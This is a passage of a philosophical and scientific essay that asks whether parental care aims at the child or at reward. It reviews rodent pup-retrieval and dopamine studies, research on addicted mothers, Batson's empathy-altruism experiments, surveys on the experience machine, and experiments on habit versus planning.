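This experiment involved no young, but it comes closer than any other in this section to supporting the claim that care is about the child. Rats learned about a pellet from a signal much like the brain's own, yet they would do little work to get the signal itself. A parent's ordinary dopamine might likewise attach value to the child without becoming something the parent pursues. However, the groups were small, and the rats did place some value on the signal, poking their noses into a hole very many times when each poke produced it. The faster stimulation did become a goal, which suggests that the strength of a reward signal can affect whether an animal starts to seek it.

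### Mothers that work for pups

If pups are a reward, a mother should learn to work for them. Viemeister, Pierce and Tyler (1964) tested this in *Bar Press Behavior Reinforced by Pup Retrieval*, using an alley with a nest at one end and a door at the other. When a mother rat pressed a bar, a light came on and the door opened, so she could fetch a pup and carry it to the nest. After some training, she had to press several times for each pup. The experimenters removed pups from the nest while she was busy so that she never ran out of pups to fetch.

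The best-performing mother pressed the bar 780 times in one session and collected 99 pups. In an earlier session of the same length, when the bar opened the door to an empty space, she had pressed it three times. W. E. Wilsoncroft reported a similar result in 1969. *Sites of Hormonal Action*, a review of how hormones affect motivation, cites his work as evidence that rats will learn to press a bar for a pup to retrieve.

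But mothers that hardly retrieved pups in the first place pressed rarely or never, which suggests that a pup is a reward only for an animal already disposed to care for it. Hormones probably contribute to that disposition. *Wired for motherhood*, a study of virgin female mice, describes an experiment by Hauser and Gandelman in which nursing mice pressed a lever for a pup far more often than virgins did.

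These experiments show that access to pups can reward behaviour, which supports the claim that reward helps to produce care. They don't show whether the mother wants the pup safe in the nest, the contact, or simply the chance to carry something. In Viemeister and colleagues' paper, some females that had stopped retrieving still pressed and ran to the pup, but they only examined it and left it where it was. This suggests that pressing is a poor measure of care.

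Experimenters can also test pups against another reward. They put a mother in one chamber with her pups and, at another time, in a different-looking chamber after an injection of cocaine. Later they let her move between the two empty chambers and record where she spends her time. Mattson and colleagues did this in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli* (2001), using three pups and a dose of 10 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. Mothers tested eight days after giving birth preferred the chamber they associated with pups, while those tested on days 10 and 16 preferred the cocaine chamber.

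The early preference for pups is impressive, given how hard rats will work for cocaine. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?*, a review of mother rats' motivation, also reports that in the first week after birth mothers come to prefer a place they associate with pups but not one they associate with food. The reversal by day 10 is consistent with a mother's attachment weakening as her pups grow up. But pups of that age still depend on her, and Viemeister and colleagues note that most mothers keep retrieving pups until about the time the pups open their eyes.

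A mother's choice of an empty chamber is also ambiguous evidence of care. She may go there because she expects to find her pups, or because she once felt good there. A rodent version of the pill test would have to separate these motives, for instance by offering her a warm dummy that smelled of pups while her real pups got cold next door.

### How mice learn to retrieve pups

*A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that reward shapes care. The experiments used virgin females, which are slow to carry stray pups back to the nest when they first meet them. The mice get faster and more reliable over several days, so the experimenters could watch this part of care develop.

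The preprint *A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice* (2022) describes three groups of mice. Six lived with a new mother and her litter, seven lived apart from pups and had five retrieval trials a day, and three lived apart from pups but had about 24 trials a day. A fluorescent sensor tracked the activity of dopamine neurons in the VTA.

On the first day, picking up a pup produced a burst of dopamine activity about as large as the one for an unexpected treat. The burst then changed as a prediction error should. In the mice that lived with pups or practised a lot, it shrank quickly over the following days while their retrieving improved. In the mice with little practice, it stayed large and they retrieved less well.

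Xie and colleagues also compared individual trials. A mouse tended to approach more slowly than usual on a trial with a large dopamine burst, and to speed up her approach on the next trial. The dopamine signal therefore seemed to affect her next approach rather than the one under way.

A second experiment manipulated what the mice expected. One tone usually meant that a pup was in a chamber the mouse could enter, and another that the pup was out of reach. A door opened after the tone. The mice barely responded to the tones, which surprised the experimenters, but during training the burst on reaching the pup shrank and a burst at the opening of the door grew. In the temporal-difference update, value spreads backwards in the same way to whatever comes before a reward. On a few trials the tone was misleading. An unexpected pup produced a larger burst than an expected one, and searching the chamber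 without finding an expected pup produced a small dip.

The team also silenced the dopamine neurons to test whether dopamine causes the learning, which recordings alone can't show. They gave some mice a light-sensitive protein that shuts down these neurons, and control mice a harmless protein. On every other trial, they shone light into the VTA while the mouse's nose was inside a circle around the pup, about 6.6 centimetres across. The two groups had retrieved pups equally well before this training. During it, the silenced mice were much slower at first, mainly because they took longer to approach the pup, and they needed more trials to catch up.

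The mice were as slow on trials without the light as on trials with it. If silencing had only made them clumsy or sluggish, they should have done better with the light off. Xie and colleagues concluded that the silencing had interfered with learning. But silencing may have done more than remove a reward. Dopamine also dips when an outcome is worse than expected, so the mice may have learned that pups were disappointing.

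This is close to the experiment imagined earlier, in which researchers block an animal's reward signals, and retrieving developed much more slowly. The silenced mice caught up, but they got normal dopamine on half their trials, so their catching up doesn't show that they could have learned without it. Other parts of care may depend less on dopamine. *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect*, a study of mice that neglect their young, cites earlier work in which depleting dopamine in one part of the brain specifically disrupted the retrieval of pups.

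It is much less clear what the mice wanted. Xie and colleagues think that contact with the pup is the basic reward. The timing fits this, because the burst began at contact and peaked just after the mouse lifted the pup, before the pup was back in the nest. If they are right, the innate drive responds to touching a pup and not to the pup's safety, and the learned desire might be for contact too. A human parent's care might attach to a baby's smile in the same way.

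Relief may also motivate parental behaviour. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, a review, points out that virgin females can find pups' distress calls unpleasant, and calls it an open question how signals from infants become attractive. A mouse that carries a crying pup home may be acting partly to stop the noise, as the father was when he first got up at night.

Later work extends the account to mothers and to rats. In *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, Pérez-Gozalbo, Gutiérrez-Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that cues predicting pups activate this area in mother rats. The area helps control dopamine neurons and is involved in prediction error. This finding also concerns how care is learned and does not show what the mother wants.

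### Parents with addictions

Addictive drugs are the closest equivalent to Olds's lever for human parents, and the main evidence against the argument that reward shapes care without becoming its goal. A parent who wants their children to do well should reject a plan that will harm them, yet some parents take drugs and neglect their children.

*Gestational Cocaine* (Williams, 2011) reports that cocaine use during pregnancy correlates strongly with child neglect. It also correlates with anxiety and depression in the mother, either of which could make it harder to look after a child. The baby may also contribute, since infants exposed to cocaine in the womb seem less able to draw normal care even from foster mothers, who have not taken the drug.

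Animal experiments make it more likely that the drug itself does some of the damage. *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect* cites studies in which giving rats cocaine before they gave birth impaired their later care. The paper itself is about mouse mothers that neglect their pups without any drug, apparently because their dopamine system works abnormally. A parent could therefore neglect a child because the system that supports care is damaged, without ever having weighed the drug against the child.

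If the drug's reward does cause some of the neglect, the parent might now care less about the child because the drug has taken the child's place. Or the parent might care as much as ever but fail to act on it because the pull of the drug is too strong at the moment of choice. Berridge's concept of "wanting" makes the second explanation plausible, since the pull can grow even when the parent neither enjoys the drug much nor thinks it worth the consequences.

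These explanations predict different behaviour between doses. Only a parent who still cares but has impaired control has a reason to enter treatment for the child's sake. In recovery, a parent who has stopped caring would have to learn to love the child again, while one with impaired control would mostly need the craving to weaken.

Some evidence favours impaired control, at least for some mothers. Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, summarise research in which new mothers' motivation to care for a child reduced their drug use. Treatments that support the relationship between mother and baby were generally better at helping mothers stop, many for the first time. Care could hardly have this effect if the drug had completely displaced it. But mothers who have lost interest in their children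 are presumably less likely to join such programmes, and a defender of hedonism can say that the baby was a better source of good feelings than the drug.

Pereira and Morrell's experiment shows that a preference for a drug can exist alongside care. They gave mother rats four small doses of cocaine, each one milligram per kilogram, an amount chosen so that roughly equal numbers would prefer the pup chamber and the cocaine chamber. They also numbed parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and concluded that one part, the infralimbic cortex, shifts the choice towards pups. After the test, all the mothers went back to their litters and were nursing within an hour, including those that had preferred the cocaine chamber. The doses were too few and too small to cause addiction, but the result is a reason not to treat every choice of a drug as a loss of care.

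Addiction is therefore strongest as evidence against the claim that care stays directed at the child. It shows that a powerful reward can change what a parent pursues, or at least what the parent manages to do. A drug may do this more easily than ordinary rewards if it resembles the faster stimulation in Millard and colleagues' experiment. Addiction is weak evidence that parents wanted good feelings all along, because a father could become addicted and neglect his daughter whether he had loved her for her own sake or for the pleasure she gave him.

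## Experiments on why people help, since 1981

Psychologists can tell people, but not mice, that someone else will look after the one in need, or that walking away will bring relief from the other's distress, and then see who still helps. C. Daniel Batson, of the University of Kansas, started publishing experiments of this kind in 1981. Most of the participants were students and the people in need were strangers, so the results apply to parents only by inference, but some of the experiments come quite close to the pill test.

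### Telling two motives apart

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the method with a story about two coworkers. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then Suzie's father sends her two tickets, and she invites John instead of Frank. Her choice showed that she had wanted the concert, because she lost interest in Frank once she could go without him.

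A man who comforts a crying friend usually feels better himself, so his comforting alone doesn't show which result he wanted. To find out, an experimenter has to let him have relief without helping. If he then leaves the friend crying, the comforting was only a means to relief, but if he keeps comforting, relief was not his only goal. Each experiment can rule out only the benefit it separates from helping, so researchers have to argue for altruism by elimination. By 1991, Batson and Shaw could cite more than 20 experiments.

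Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling empathy for someone in need produces an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. He uses "empathy" to mean sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He separates it from personal distress, such as feeling alarmed, upset or anxious, which he expects to make people seek relief for themselves. He accepts that plenty of helping is selfish. He also doesn't treat sacrifice as necessary for altruism or as proof of it, since an effortless hug can be altruistic and a martyr may want glory.

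### Leaving, or taking the shocks

In a 1981 experiment described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each participant watched what seemed to be a live closed-circuit broadcast of another student, Elaine, trying to do a task while receiving electric shocks. The broadcast was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to the shocks. The experimenter then asked whether the participant would take her place.

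Batson and colleagues told some participants that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, and told others that they could leave. They also gave each participant a values and interests questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Because people tend to feel more empathy for someone similar, the researchers made her answers either similar to the participant's own or different. Forty-four women took part, 11 in each of the four conditions.

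| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Among the women who were free to leave, ten of the 11 who felt for Elaine offered to take the shocks, compared with two of the 11 who felt little empathy. If empathy were just an unpleasant feeling that people want to stop, the first group should have left. With groups this small, one woman moves a figure by nine percentage points, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap between two and ten.

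Later experiments with another kind of need and another way of escaping produced the same pattern, with one exception. When the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even participants who reported a lot of empathy mostly helped only if escape was hard. This doesn't refute Batson, since an altruistic desire can lose to a stronger one. But it does suggest that the students' concern for a stranger was fairly weak, whereas most parents would presumably accept a painful shock to spare their child one.

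A defender of egoism can object that a woman who felt for Elaine might have taken the shocks because she expected to keep thinking about her if she left. The objection is stronger for families, because hardly anyone expects to walk away from a suffering child and soon forget about it. Stocks and colleagues tested it in 2009 by varying how easily students thought they could put the other person out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when forgetting seemed easy. The pill would similarly keep a parent from being troubled by the child's suffering, but it would also supply years of apparent affection, whereas the students expected only to forget a stranger's trouble.

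### Guilt, shame and failing on purpose

People might also help because they want to avoid looking bad. Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986 with notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student. They asked some participants to imagine how she felt and others to read the notes objectively, and later invited everyone to spend time with her. In one condition, they used sealed envelopes and anonymous forms so that nobody would know who refused. Even in that condition, participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had read objectively.

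Even when a sealed envelope keeps a refusal secret from others, the participant may still feel guilty. Batson's group therefore looked for situations in which people could avoid helping with a clear conscience. In one experiment, participants could volunteer to take another student's shocks, but they then had to pass a test to qualify. The experimenters told some of them that most students passed and others that most failed. When the test is hard, someone who only wants to avoid guilt can volunteer, make little effort, and fail without being blamed.

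Participants with little empathy did worse on the hard test than on the easy one, which fits that motive. Those with a lot of empathy did better on the hard one, working to pass even though they had an excuse for failing. This result is hard to explain by guilt, unless they also expected to feel bad about not having tried.

Many people believe in a God who knows what they have decided and may punish them for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this fear could be why they help. None of these procedures rules that out. A simple check for the pill test would be to compare religious parents with atheist ones. If both refuse at similar rates, fear of divine punishment is probably not the main reason.

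### Helping without hearing how it turned out

In 1989 Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed the empathic-joy hypothesis, the selfish explanation that comes closest to the dispute about parents. They thought that someone who feels empathy "helps in order to be happy", and that the goal is the reward of sharing the other person's joy when things improve.

The earlier experiments don't count against the idea that people help in order to feel empathic joy. In one of them, Batson's group told participants that they would be able to save someone from electric shocks, then told some of them that the shocks had been cancelled by chance. Participants with high empathy felt better whenever the other person was safe, whether or not they had helped. This counts against the idea that people help in order to feel proud of themselves, but it is consistent with empathic joy, which should be just as strong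 when the rescue comes from someone else or from luck.

Smith and colleagues separated the helper's joy from the other person's welfare by telling some participants that they would hear how their help had worked out and others that they would not. Without feedback, helpers can improve someone's life but can't expect to find out that they did. The pill does the reverse, since it guarantees good news without improving anyone's life. People with high empathy who expect no feedback should still help more than others if they want the other person to be better off, but not if they want the joy.

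In the comparison Smith and colleagues had planned, participants in the high-empathy condition helped more than those in the low-empathy condition, with or without feedback. But a check on the experimental manipulation had failed, so Smith and colleagues set this comparison aside and instead sorted participants by how much empathy they reported minus how much distress. Without feedback, this score made no difference to helping, as the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts.

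Batson and Shaw doubt that the difference score was a valid measure in this procedure. They are not neutral, but there is also reason for caution because people who report more empathy than distress may differ from others in many ways, and random assignment no longer balances those differences once the researchers regroup the participants. Batson and Shaw thought the results slightly favoured altruism but put little confidence in that, and the experiment doesn't settle much either way.

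Batson and colleagues reported three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, participants with high or low empathy for a young woman in need had a chance to help her, and only some expected to hear whether she improved. The results were consistent with empathy producing a desire for her welfare, and did not follow the pattern that the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts.

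The other two experiments offered no chance to help. Participants heard an interview with a person in need, then read what they believed were experts' estimates of the chance that the person would be substantially better by the time of a second interview. The figure was 20%, 50% or 80%. They then chose between hearing the second interview with that person and hearing an interview with somebody else. Someone looking for empathic joy should choose the same person more often as the chance of improvement rises.

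Participants with high empathy chose to hear from the same person more often than those with low empathy, and their choices did not rise steadily with the odds of good news. Participants with low empathy showed a hint of such a rise, but it was only marginally significant. Batson and Shaw suggest that the low-empathy participants may have been the ones interested in the pleasure of a happy ending.

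The choice at 20% is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to the pill. Good news was unlikely, and anyone who wanted only a comfortable belief could have picked the other interview and imagined a recovery. But the participants could do nothing for the person by listening, so their choice showed a wish to know. A selfish person might share that wish if not knowing is unpleasant.

The prediction of a steady rise also assumes that joy depends on how well the other person is doing. It could instead depend on surprise, as the reward prediction error does. If improvement counts as 1, no improvement counts as 0, and p is the chance of improvement, then good news brings a surprise of 1 − p and bad news a disappointment of p. The average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p, which is zero whether the chance is 20%, 50% or 80%. Someone who wanted this kind of pleasure would have no reason to prefer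 the higher odds, so the lack of a steady rise is evidence only against empathic joy that depends on how well the other person is doing.

The feedback experiments have a related weakness. Helpers who are never told whether their help worked may still get empathic reward from believing that it did. A student who has helped the young woman can go home, assume that it worked, and feel pleased. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to offer a way of helping that works but that helpers expect they will later believe failed. That would be difficult to arrange in a laboratory, though parents do something similar when they provide in their wills for children who have stopped speaking to them.

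These experiments test what people are aiming at when they decide, so even a perfect result would be evidence only against Garson's inferential hedonism, not against his reinforcement hedonism. A student could have become kind through years of empathic reward and still help when no such reward is available. We would expect this if reward shapes care without becoming its goal.

### Sadness and oneness

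The social psychologist Robert Cialdini has offered two other explanations. In 1987 he and his colleagues argued that empathy for a suffering person makes people sad, and they help because helping cheers them up. If so, anything else that cheers them up should work as well as helping. According to Batson and Shaw, the original experiments may also have distracted participants from the person in need. In a cleaner design, experimenters tell people to expect a pleasant experience whether or not they help. That experience is a mild version of the drug that replaces a mother's lost pleasure but does nothing for her son.

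Schaller and Cialdini used this design in 1988 and claimed only weak support for their explanation. The amount of help people offered fitted their explanation better than altruism, but the result was statistically reliable only in an uncorrected analysis that took account of the time of semester. The proportion who helped at all fitted altruism at least as well. Batson's group ran two similar experiments in 1989. In one, participants could take another student's shocks, and in the other they could help a young woman who was supporting her brother and sister after their parents' death. In both, empathy led to more helping even when participants expected their mood to improve whether or not they helped. Batson and Shaw concluded that Cialdini's explanation was probably wrong, but acknowledged that they might be mistaken.

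In 1997, Cialdini proposed a second explanation, that people help those with whom they feel oneness. He and his colleagues asked participants to pick the pair of overlapping circles that best matched their relationship with the person in need, and to rate how much they would use the word "we" to describe the two of them. Oneness seemed to explain the helping, and empathy seemed to explain nothing further. If people feel that the other person is partly themselves, helping might still be selfish.

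Batson's group objected to the methods, ran two experiments that avoided the problems they had found, and reported that empathy did affect helping. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues replied in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that a fair test must properly measure every reasonable selfish alternative and then check whether empathy still makes a difference. That demand is sensible, but it is hard to say when anyone would have met it, because critics can always think of another reasonable alternative.

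The Stanford Encyclopedia has a better answer. A 30-year-old who saves for her old age is being selfish because she will be the 70-year-old who gets the money. Overlapping circles don't measure whether people believe they are the same person as someone else. A mother who says "we slept badly" about herself and her baby still knows that they are two people. Even a strong sense of oneness wouldn't give her a reason to take the pill, because the baby would still suffer.

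### Sober and Wilson's alternatives and May's answer

Sober and Wilson, whose evolutionary argument Garson relies on, thought that Batson's experiments could not refute egoism because new selfish explanations still fitted the data. In *Unto Others* (2000), a reply named after their book, Batson answered that the experiments had already ruled out the explanations Sober and Wilson offered.

The philosopher Joshua May replied differently to an objection he considered among the strongest, which revises Cialdini's account of mood. People who are sad about someone's plight may want relief from that particular sadness, and may want it to come from helping. The promise of an unrelated treat would then be no substitute, and the mood experiments would prove nothing.

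May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, argues that this explanation isn't egoistic. The desire it describes involves both the helper and the other person, and Sober and Wilson had put such desires in a category of their own. May thinks they should be sorted by whose benefit they require. For example, Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care whether she likes it, so his desire is selfish even though it involves her. Nate sees a woman trapped under a car and immediately wants to be the one who saves her. Although this desire is partly about himself, it is altruistic because it can't be satisfied unless she benefits. May calls her an "essential beneficiary" of the desire.

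A desire to relieve one's sadness by actually helping someone also can't be satisfied unless that person benefits. By May's definition, anyone who has this desire as an ultimate one is a counterexample to egoism.

May's objection works against the explanation as stated, but an egoist can avoid it with a small change in wording. A father may want to be relieved by his daughter's actual recovery, or he may want only to feel relieved and believe that she is better. The pill would fully satisfy the second desire, which benefits only him, but not the first, which requires that she benefit too. May's objection therefore doesn't apply to the second version of Sober and Wilson's alternative, which is close to the empathic-joy hypothesis. The evidence against that version has to come from the experiments on feedback and second interviews, which have weaknesses of their own.

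Refuting egoism would not establish altruism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, people may follow a social norm or moral principle for its own sake, and Batson's experiments were not designed to exclude this. A parent might refuse the pill because they believe good parents would refuse it. That motive is neither selfish nor a desire for the child's welfare. Some helping may also come from habit, with no ultimate desire behind it.

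### From students and strangers to parents

Batson thinks the results apply to families because empathy for strangers may be a generalized form of the parental instinct, a suggestion presented in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009). Batson and Shaw had already used a parent's attachment to a child as their model of attachment in general. They thought this attachment probably had a genetic basis, but that thinking could extend it widely, as when people adopt. They also expected stronger attachment to produce stronger empathy. If they are right, parents should show the same motive as the students, but more strongly.

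The inference is reasonable, but parents also have more to gain from their children than students have from Elaine. A student who declines to help loses very little, whereas a parent who abandons a child can expect guilt, grief and the contempt of relatives, possibly for decades. Parents may therefore be more altruistic than the participants but also have stronger selfish reasons to help, which would make their behaviour harder to interpret. The experiments also lasted an afternoon, too short to show whether care survives when the rewards stop. They gave participants little chance to avoid feeling empathy in the first place, which people sometimes do.

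Warneken and Tomasello found that children of about 18 months would cross a room to pick up a clothes peg an adult had dropped, even when it meant leaving a new toy. There is also some evidence that children rewarded for helping become less inclined to help for its own sake. This counts against a simple theory in which reward strengthens whatever behavior it follows, although the children may have learned from the reward that helping is a way to get rewards.

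Small samples are another concern, because many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate. A preregistered 2018 study by McAuliffe and colleagues, with 680 online participants, clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. But egoists accept that link and disagree only about the motive behind it. Repeating the empathic-joy experiments on the same scale would be more useful for the dispute about parents.

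### Surveys on the experience machine

Most people in surveys refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine, but this may not show that they want more than good feelings or care about staying in touch with reality. They could be refusing because people tend to prefer what they already have, and plugging in means giving up a familiar life for an unfamiliar one.

De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already connected and could leave. 13% chose to leave when reality was life in a maximum-security prison, and about half did when it was life as a rich artist in Monaco. The second figure is more revealing, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. The most likely reason seems to be that they were attached to the life they knew.

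Some of that attachment may be to people. A student who stays in the machine keeps the parents and friends they remember, even though those people are simulations. De Brigard's survey can't separate loyalty to them from a general dislike of change.

Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo from people's answers about the experience machine. He described a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine more. Participants chose which life would be best for Boris from now on. They split almost evenly, although a large majority had rejected the machine in Weijers's version of the original question. This suggests that answers to the usual question greatly overstate how much people value reality for its own sake. But Weijers also told participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family, which are what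 a parent would be thinking about.

The pill question has the same bias towards the status quo, because the parent starts out with true beliefs and has to give them up. To reverse it in the same way, suppose a doctor tells a mother that she took the pill a year ago. Her daughter seems cheerful to her but is ill and frightened, and an antidote would let the mother see this and help. Keeping the happy illusion is now the status quo. Parents who refuse both the pill and the antidote are mostly defending whatever life they have. But if they refuse the pill and ask for the antidote, attachment to the status quo can't explain both answers.

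## Habit and planning in animals and people, since 1981

Habit is hard to spot because it usually produces the same behaviour as planning. A father who warms a bottle of formula every evening may be predicting that it will settle his daughter (model-based control), or he may be repeating something that has worked before (model-free control). Suppose a doctor tells him at noon that this formula has been making her ill. If he plans, he makes her something else that evening. If he acts on habit, he starts warming the usual bottle before he remembers what the doctor said. Since 1981 experimenters have set up similar changes in studies of rats, then of people, and more recently of people whose choices affect someone else.

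### Rats and food they no longer want

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a method now known as outcome devaluation. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and got a second kind free, whatever they did. The researchers then used illness to put some rats off the food they had worked for and a control group off the free food. Finally, they gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

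A model-free rat has a stored value for pressing the lever, built up from past meals. Because the rat fell ill away from the lever, that value has not changed, and it should press as before. A model-based rat predicts that pressing will bring a food it now finds disgusting, so it should hold back. The test only works if no food is delivered. Otherwise the model-free rat would taste the pellets and learn to stop as well, and the two kinds of rat would soon behave the same.

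In both experiments, the rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. The controls had been ill too, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Further tests showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

This seems to conflict with Dickinson's other experiment, in which a rat sought sugar water as eagerly as before until it tasted some. The results probably differ because experimenters usually pair the food with illness several times, so the rat can taste the food after it has become unpleasant.

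The amount of training also matters. According to *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), rats normally respond to a change in the food's value after limited training, but after extended training they keep pressing for food they don't want. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area, part of the prefrontal cortex, ignored the change even after limited training. They could still learn to press, so habit seems able to control the behaviour from early on if planning is unavailable.

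### How a brain might choose between habit and planning

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation for the effect of training. In their model, each of the two systems estimates how good an action is and how uncertain that estimate is. When the systems disagree, the one with the more precise prediction controls behaviour, as Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues summarise it in *Prosocial learning* (2023).

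Planning works well with little experience. A rat that knows the lever brings pellets, and that the pellets are nasty, can combine the two facts without ever having pressed the lever for a nasty pellet. But looking several steps ahead takes a lot of work and introduces errors that practice doesn't entirely remove. A stored value needs many trials because each one changes it only slightly, but it becomes very accurate if the world stays the same.

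Suppose, using invented numbers, that after 20 presses the planning estimate could be off by 2 and the stored value by 5. After 2,000 presses, the planning estimate could be off by 1.5 and the stored value by 0.5. The rat relies on whichever is more certain, so it plans at first and later acts on habit. If the food then becomes disgusting, the stored value is badly wrong, but nothing has happened at the lever to make it less certain, so the rat keeps acting on habit.

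Precision can't be the only consideration. Navidi and colleagues cite evidence that planning takes mental effort and that people shift towards model-free control under acute stress or when they have a lot on their minds. In *When will's wont wants wanting*, Dayan (2021) uses the distinction between model-free control and planning, among others, to think about conflicts between temptations and long-term goals.

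### The two-step task

Experimenters studying people mostly use the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with electric shocks. The participant first chooses between two images. Each image leads to its own coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone otherwise. In the zone, the participant chooses between two pictures and then finds out whether the result is a shock. The chance of a shock from each picture drifts throughout the experiment, so the participant has to keep learning.

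Suppose image A usually leads to the blue zone and image B to the yellow one. A participant picks A, lands in yellow by chance, and gets no shock. A model-free learner picks A again because A turned out well, whereas a model-based learner switches to B because yellow seems safe and B is more likely to lead there.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual zone, good result | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
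| Usual zone, bad result | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual zone, good result | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Unusual zone, bad result | Switches | Repeats the choice |

Researchers then estimate how much each system contributes to a person's choices, using a weight written ω:

value of an image = ω × (planned value) + (1 − ω) × (stored value)

Suppose the best picture in the blue zone has a 0.4 chance of avoiding a shock and the best one in yellow has a 0.8 chance. The planned value of A is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, and that of B is 0.68. If A has done well lately, the stored values might be 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. A person with ω at 0.8 leans towards B, by 0.644 to 0.556, but with ω at 0.3 would lean towards A, by 0.646 to 0.554.

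Most people show a mixture of the two patterns. The estimates need some caution, because someone who plans with a mistaken idea of how the task works may make choices that look model-free. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found no difference in how well their model fitted choices made for oneself and for others, which makes it less likely that the problem explains the result of their comparison.

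### Salt-starved rats and a lever they had learned to avoid

When a habit survives devaluation, a value has failed to change when it should. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that a value can also change immediately.

The experiment used 12 rats. One metal lever slid into the cage with a sound just before salt water ran into the rat's mouth through a tube. The water was about three times as salty as seawater, which is too strong for rats to usually drink. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

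After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the lever appeared without any salt water, and the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one. More than 80% of them also made the licking movements that Berridge takes as a sign of liking. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

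The temporal-difference rule can't produce this result from the lever's stored value. That value was negative, and it would have turned positive only after the rats had tasted the salt in their new state and found it good, probably several times. But they reacted the first time the lever appeared in that state, so their brains must have combined a memory of what the lever predicted with the body's current need. Robinson and Berridge call this model-based, but in an unusual sense, because the rats had no memory of the salt ever being pleasant.

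Robinson and Berridge describe the calculation with this formula:

pull of the cue = (learned reward + log κ) + γ × (value of what comes next)

The factor κ represents the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If the learned reward is −2 and a shortage of salt raises log κ to 5, the result is +3 before counting anything that comes later. But the sugar lever did not gain value, so κ must apply specifically to cues for salt, and the formula doesn't show how.

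Juechems and Summerfield similarly object that Berridge's theory doesn't describe exactly how the body's state is represented. They prefer a theory in which reward is how much closer the body's state gets to a set level. If the body has all the salt it needs, salt that pushes it 3 units too high is worth −3. If the body is 5 units short, the same salt reduces the gap from 5 to 2 and is worth +3. This explains why the taste changes from bad to good, but it explains the rush to the lever only if the brain can also predict the salt's effect before the rat tastes it. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire set levels for goals such as financial security and moral worth, which goes far beyond what the rat experiments can support.

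Earlier experiments had seemed to show the opposite. Rats newly short of salt did not perform actions that had once produced it until they had tasted it again. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes the two findings as an apparent contradiction. Robinson and Berridge think the cue explains the difference. A lever in plain view can itself become attractive, whereas a rat deciding whether to act relies on how the action turned out before, and this action had turned out badly. The distinction isn't always clear. In some older studies, salt-starved rats did press more on a lever paired with salt, but the lever may have worked as a cue as well as a tool.

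So an animal's values can change with the state of its body, without new trials, at least where an innate drive is involved. Salt hunger is a very old drive, and the experiment doesn't show that a purely learned preference could reverse as quickly.

### Learning to win points for somebody else

The salt lever drew the rats even though they had no practised routine for approaching it. Psychologists call such responses to cues Pavlovian. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, apply the same distinctions to helping. A woman might pick up a crying baby through planning or habit, or simply because the cry draws her.

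In 2016 Patricia Lockwood and colleagues studied how people learn to help. Participants in a brain scanner chose between symbols that could win rewards for themselves, for another person or for nobody. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, a 2021 paper, used this kind of task. In that version, one symbol in each pair won points 75% of the time and the other 25%, and participants made 48 choices for each recipient.

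People learned to win rewards for another person, but more slowly than for themselves. Activity in part of the brain's anterior cingulate cortex tracked the reward prediction error only when the rewards were for someone else. More empathic participants learned faster for the other person.

This is good evidence that a stranger's gain can drive learning through prediction errors. It doesn't show whether that learning was model-free, because each choice led directly to its result, so planning and habit would have led to much the same choices of symbols.

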